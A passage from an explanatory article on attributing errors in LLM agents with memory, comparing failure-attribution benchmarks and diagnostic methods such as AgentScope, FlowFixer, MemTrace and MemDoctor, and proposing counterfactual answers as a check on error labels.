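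The order of replacement also affects the result. Suppose that in each of ten errors, the memory system recorded a fact badly and its search would have missed even a good record. AgingBench corrects the search first, which fixes none of the errors, and then the records, which fixes all ten, so it counts ten writing errors. An evaluator who corrected the records first would count ten retrieval errors. Running the replacements in both orders would show that both stages need repair.

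Yuan and colleagues avoid choosing an order for the stages by testing every combination of three methods of writing memories and three methods of retrieving them. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across the retrieval methods, but varied by only 3 to 8 percentage points across the writing methods. Because the comparison uses real methods instead of perfect ones, it shows which available change would help most, but not how much accuracy is lost at each stage.

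### Comparing the answers at each stage

Stage values give the number of wrong answers but not what those answers were. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 bills wrong when it reads both projects' terms and 3 wrong when it reads only Alder's. The difference suggests that it confused the projects, but the shorter text may also have reduced ordinary slips. Comparing the ten wrong bills with their counterfactual answers, the amounts Birch's terms would give, would help separate the two explanations. If seven match exactly, the agent almost certainly confused the projects, whereas if none match, slips are more likely.

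Comparing answers also requires less access than replacing stages, because the evaluator needs only the agent's replies. It works even when a company hides its assistant's memory. To replace stages, the evaluator has to control the agent's search and records and know which messages contain each fact.

Stage replacement can separate forgetting from reasoning failure, which a counterfactual answer can't do. Suppose the agent bills Alder $960, the price without the discount. If it bills $864 when given all its relevant stored records, the discount was in memory and the search missed it. If it bills $864 only when given the original messages, the memory system failed to store the discount properly. If it still bills $960 when given only Alder's terms, the error is in the model's reasoning.

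## Attributing the error from the agent's records

When a company's agent sends a customer the wrong bill, the company has to diagnose the error without a second reference answer. It usually has a log of what the agent read, which tools it called and what it wrote at each step. Researchers call identifying the faulty step or component from such a log *failure attribution*.

### Three ways of reading a log

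Who&When (2025), an early benchmark for this task, contains 184 logs of failed runs in which several LLM agents worked together. People marked the agent at fault in each log and the step where it went wrong. A program assembled the agent team in 126 of the logs, and people designed it in the other 58.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, list the three strategies that the benchmark introduced for an LLM judge.

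- *All at once.* The judge reads the whole log and names the step.
- *Step by step.* The judge reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether it was the mistake.
- *Binary search.* The judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains. A 32-step log takes five decisions, but one wrong decision sends the search to the wrong part of the log.

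Early results were poor even for leading models. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) reran the first two strategies in *Diagnosing with Insights* and compared them with their own system, AgentScope. The table shows how often each method identified the exact step when the judge did not have the correct solution to the task.

| Method | Judge model | Who&When, assembled by program | Who&When, designed by people | AgentErrata |
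|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | GPT-4o | 16.7% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 15.1% | 17.2% | 8.9% |
| AgentScope | GPT-4o | 28.6% | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| All at once | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Step by step | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.1% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| AgentScope | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% | 25.9% | 35.0% |

AgentScope first turns the log into a graph and records the purpose, action and result of each step. It then runs separate checks for ten kinds of failure, such as a tool call that doesn't fit the purpose the agent just stated. Finally, a judge chooses the failure that best explains the outcome.

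AgentErrata is a set of 303 logs that Bi and colleagues made by injecting faults into successful runs, so they knew the faulty step in each. AgentScope has its largest lead on this set, but it has an advantage there because the injected faults come from the same list of ten kinds that it checks for.

Bi and colleagues also report that AgentScope reached 78% on the logs from program-assembled teams, counting any answer within three steps of the right one as correct. Similar logs in a later benchmark average eight steps (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*). In an eight-step log, always guessing step 4 would count as correct unless the right answer was step 8.

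Giving AgentScope the correct solution made little difference. Across three judge models and three sets of logs, it changed the number of correct diagnoses by at most five, and results on AgentErrata were slightly worse with the solution. This is encouraging for real deployments, where nobody has the solution, but it may not apply to memory errors. A loop or a failed tool call is visible in the log, whereas an agent that bills Alder at Birch's rate may retrieve a record, multiply correctly and send the invoice without the log showing any error. The closest of AgentScope's ten kinds of error is the use of irrelevant or misleading context, which the judge can recognise here only if it has information showing that the record belongs to Birch.

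### When several steps share the blame

Part of the low accuracy comes from disagreement about which mistake to identify. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most consequential one. When Bi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge, it often chose a later step in the same chain of errors, such as the one where the agent submitted its answer. Who&When counts that choice as wrong, although a developer might find it useful.

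In and colleagues had three experts independently mark whether each step in 289 logs contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement reflected different ideas about how to do the task. For example, one analyst might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that began by writing code.

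According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks made LLM judges look worse than they are. They scored judges on how closely the judges' ranking of steps matched the experts', and every model did better than chance. On logs from human-designed teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, against 0.13 for random guessing. But this measure gives credit for partial agreement, so a higher score doesn't show that the judge would find the exact step more often. Some of the disagreement may also have come from how strict each expert was, since the experts could mark as many steps as they liked.

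Memory errors are open to the same kind of disagreement. Suppose a system stores "20% discount" without a customer's name, a search for Alder's terms returns it, and the model applies it to Alder's bill without checking whose discount it is. Correcting any one of these steps would have prevented the wrong bill. It therefore makes sense to ask a judge to list every step whose correction would have prevented the failure, rather than choose one.

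### Testing a proposed cause

A judge's verdict is a hypothesis, and some later methods test it. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods, AgenTracer and CausalFlow, which change a suspected step and replay the run to see whether the failure disappears.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, test a diagnosis by acting on it. Their system, FlowFixer, works on agents made of connected, ready-made components, such as a travel planner in which one component gathers a travel guide and another writes the itinerary.

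1. FlowFixer converts the log of the failed run into a list of components with their inputs, outputs and settings.
2. An LLM writes conditions that each component should meet. The itinerary must not be empty, for example, and must fit the user's budget.
3. FlowFixer checks these conditions against what each component produced.
4. It gives each component a suspicion score, which is higher if the component broke more conditions and if it ran earlier, because an early fault can make later components look faulty.
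5. For the main suspect, an LLM chooses a cause from a list of sixteen, such as a badly written prompt.
6. FlowFixer proposes a change, rejects it if it would break other parts of the workflow, and otherwise runs the changed workflow.

FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of the failures. A successful repair is better evidence for a diagnosis than a plausible explanation, but it isn't proof. For example, telling the itinerary component to recheck the budget could compensate for a mistake in an earlier component. A single success could also be luck, since agents vary from run to run.

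Replay is harder when the suspected error is in a memory operation from long ago. Deng and colleagues point out that correcting the operation means rebuilding the memory and replaying perhaps hundreds of later interactions, then repeating this for every other suspected operation. Even after the right correction, a later operation may fail for an unrelated reason and leave the answer wrong.

### Following a fact through memory

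Deng and colleagues' method, MemTrace, avoids replay. They add code to a memory system to log each operation, such as extracting a fact, updating a record or searching, along with the data it read and produced. These logs form a graph that connects a message from an early session to every record derived from it and to any answer that used those records. The graphs average about 2,260 nodes.

The aim is to find the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer if everything after it had worked. The search runs forward from the original conversation.

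1. MemTrace looks for the messages most likely to contain the needed fact, using the question and the correct answer as search terms.
2. An LLM inspects the operations that used the earliest of these messages.
3. If an operation handled the fact correctly, the LLM adds the relevant outputs to its list and continues from the earliest item.
4. It stops when it finds the operation that lost or changed the fact.

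In one case, Mem0 had stored that Dave went to a car show "last weekend". After a later message about a different show, it changed the record to "last Friday", replacing the first visit with the second. A question about the first visit could then produce the date of the second. Comparing answers would reveal the confusion, but only the record's history shows that it happened during an update.

To test MemTrace, Deng and colleagues collected 160 failures, 40 from each of four memory systems, and labelled the faulty operation in each by hand. They examined 230 apparent failures to find these. Of the other 70, 67 were caused by errors in the benchmark's question or answer key, and 3 were acceptable answers that the LLM judge had rejected. So about 30% of the apparent failures weren't the memory system's fault. An evaluator should check the answer key before blaming the agent.

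The next table shows how often GPT-5.4 named the exact operation when it read the log all at once, searched the recorded operations by keyword, or used MemTrace's graph search.

| Memory system | Log all at once | Keyword search | Graph search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context (keeps recent conversation in the prompt) | 0% | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| RAG (stores the raw conversation and searches it) | 52.5% | 87.5% | 65.8% |
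| Mem0 (extracts and updates facts) | 5.0% | 55.0% | 59.2% |
| EverMemOS (extracts memories and can search twice) | 17.5% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| All four | 18.8% | 46.3% | 38.1% |

Because the logs were so long, the first method could use only the last 600,000 tokens and often missed the early operations. Keyword search worked best for RAG, whose errors all occur late, in the search or the answer. The graph was slightly better for Mem0, where many errors begin when the system extracts or updates a fact.

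With the graph, GPT-5.4 identified the kind of error in 55% of EverMemOS failures but the exact operation at fault in only 7.5%. A developer would often have known which stage to examine but not where in that stage to look.

MemTrace also depends on the correct answer, which a company usually lacks when it investigates a complaint. The first step retrieved 70% of the messages containing the evidence when it used the question and the correct answer, 60% with the question alone, and 62% with the question and the agent's own wrong answer. The wrong answer could be more useful in cases of contamination. When an agent names StarlingBank instead of ZephyrBank, a search for "StarlingBank" should lead to the message about the other person's app.

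Even imperfect diagnoses can help. Deng and colleagues used MemTrace to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and after three rounds Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When a model rewrote all three prompts without a diagnosis, the score fell to 44.7%. The comparison probably exaggerates MemTrace's contribution, because that model saw only the final answering step, even though two of the prompts controlled earlier stages.

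### Planting errors and following them

Another way to learn what a log can reveal is to plant a known error and see what happens to it. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this with an assistant that remembers both text and images, using a false fact as the error.

1. They chose a question that the assistant answered correctly.
2. They rewrote the record it relied on to state a plausible wrong value, and checked that the record now led to that value.
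3. They let the assistant process the rest of the conversation and asked the question.
4. They repeated the run with a control edit that changed only the order of the sentences in the record.
5. If the answer became wrong, they restored the one fact and asked again.

The control run is necessary because a model that processes a conversation again may write later records differently, even when no fact has changed.

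With a false value in the record, 45% of the answers were wrong, compared with 2% in the control runs, a rise of 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35 to 53). Deleting the fact instead of falsifying it raised the error rate by 25 points. False values raised the error rate by 68 points when nothing else in memory contained the right value, compared with 10 points when other records or images still supported the correct answer.

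The assistant cited the altered record in 97% of the wrong answers that followed a false value. A judge that checks whether the answer follows from the evidence will therefore find nothing wrong with the reasoning, and may miss the error in the record.

Across all the kinds of error Jiang and colleagues planted, 267 answers became wrong. Restoring the fact corrected 209 of them. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred in the control run, and 3 stayed wrong. Without these checks, the researchers would have attributed all 267 failures to the planted errors instead of 209.

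They also tested distraction by adding the two most similar records that the search had left out. This caused no more errors than adding the two least similar ones (8% in both cases). A record can resemble a question without containing a rival value, so the result doesn't show that neighbouring sessions are harmless.

MemDoctor, a diagnostic system, works backwards from the answer. It asks the assistant's own model which facts the question needs and whether the retrieved records contain them. If a fact is missing, MemDoctor first looks for it in the records that the search ranked lower. Finding it there would point to a retrieval error. It then checks earlier versions of the records, where finding the fact would point to an update error. If the fact is in neither place, or is wrong in every version, MemDoctor attributes the error to the original writing of the records.

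On 247 failures caused by planted errors, it identified the right stage 67% of the time. This required telling the model whether its answer was correct and allowing up to five attempts. About 58% of the failures that Jiang and colleagues produced came from the retrieval stage, so if the 247 cases had a similar mix, always choosing retrieval would have been right more than half the time.

False values were the hardest to diagnose. When the model wasn't told that the answer was wrong, it reported no error in two thirds of these cases. When it was told, it usually attributed the error to the answering stage, because the record seemed to support the answer. An evaluator who relied on these diagnoses would count many memory errors as reasoning errors.

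### How reliable the labels are

Researchers often use an LLM to label thousands of errors and then ask people to check a sample. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LongDS-Bench* for agents that analyse data over long conversations, which averaged 33 requests each. A user might define highly active customers as those with at least 10 sessions, later raise the minimum to 20, and then ask for a result under the original definition. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, labelled 3,207 wrong answers using the agents' code and the reference solutions.

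People then checked two samples of 200 labels. In the first, they labelled the errors without seeing Codex's labels and agreed with it 81.5% of the time. In the second, they saw Codex's labels and evidence and agreed 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.75 for the first sample and 0.87 for the second. The second sample deliberately included borderline cases, which should have lowered agreement, so seeing Codex's labels probably influenced the people checking them.

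The blind figure is therefore the better guide. If it held for the whole set, a person would disagree with Codex on about 590 of the 3,207 labels. That many disagreements wouldn't undermine the broad finding that at least half of each model's errors came from managing a long analysis, but they could change comparisons between similar categories.

The most common label, "cascade error", also does not identify the original cause. It means the agent handled the current request correctly but relied on a wrong result from an earlier one. To learn whether the error began in memory or reasoning, a developer has to trace it back to that earlier request.

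Human labels of where an error began can also be uncertain. In the first round of labelling for MemTrace, pairs of annotators disagreed on between 3% and 46% of the failures they had both examined, although they had more than ten pages of guidelines and knew the memory systems well. They settled cases without a majority by discussion, and the resulting consensus labels may hide real uncertainty.

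### A counterfactual answer as a check

A counterfactual answer could help check these labels because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the log. None of the studies above tested this proposal.

Suppose a judge labels 200 wrong bills as reasoning failures, and 50 of them equal the amount that a neighbouring project's terms would give. If 5% of errors with other causes match by coincidence, the earlier formula estimates the share caused by contamination as (0.25 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 0.21. The judge would then have mislabelled about 42 contamination errors as reasoning failures. The logs for the 50 matching bills are the ones to reread.

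The check would be especially useful when an answer seems to follow from a false record, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. If the false value matches another customer's discount, the developer should probably look at how it got into the record, even though the judge faulted only the answer.

LongDS-Bench would suit this method because every request comes with reference code. For the question about highly active customers, an evaluator could run the code with a limit of 20 sessions instead of 10. If an agent's answer matches the result but Codex labelled the error as a coding mistake, the label is worth rechecking. The judge should choose a label before seeing the counterfactual answer, since people agreed with Codex more when they could see its choice.

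A company could also compute counterfactual answers after a complaint. If a customer received the wrong bill, a program could recalculate it under the terms of every other customer in the agent's memory and look for totals that match the wrong one. With hundreds of customers, some matches would be coincidences, so the company would need placebo sessions for comparison. It could then check the log to see whether the agent had retrieved any of the matching customers' records.
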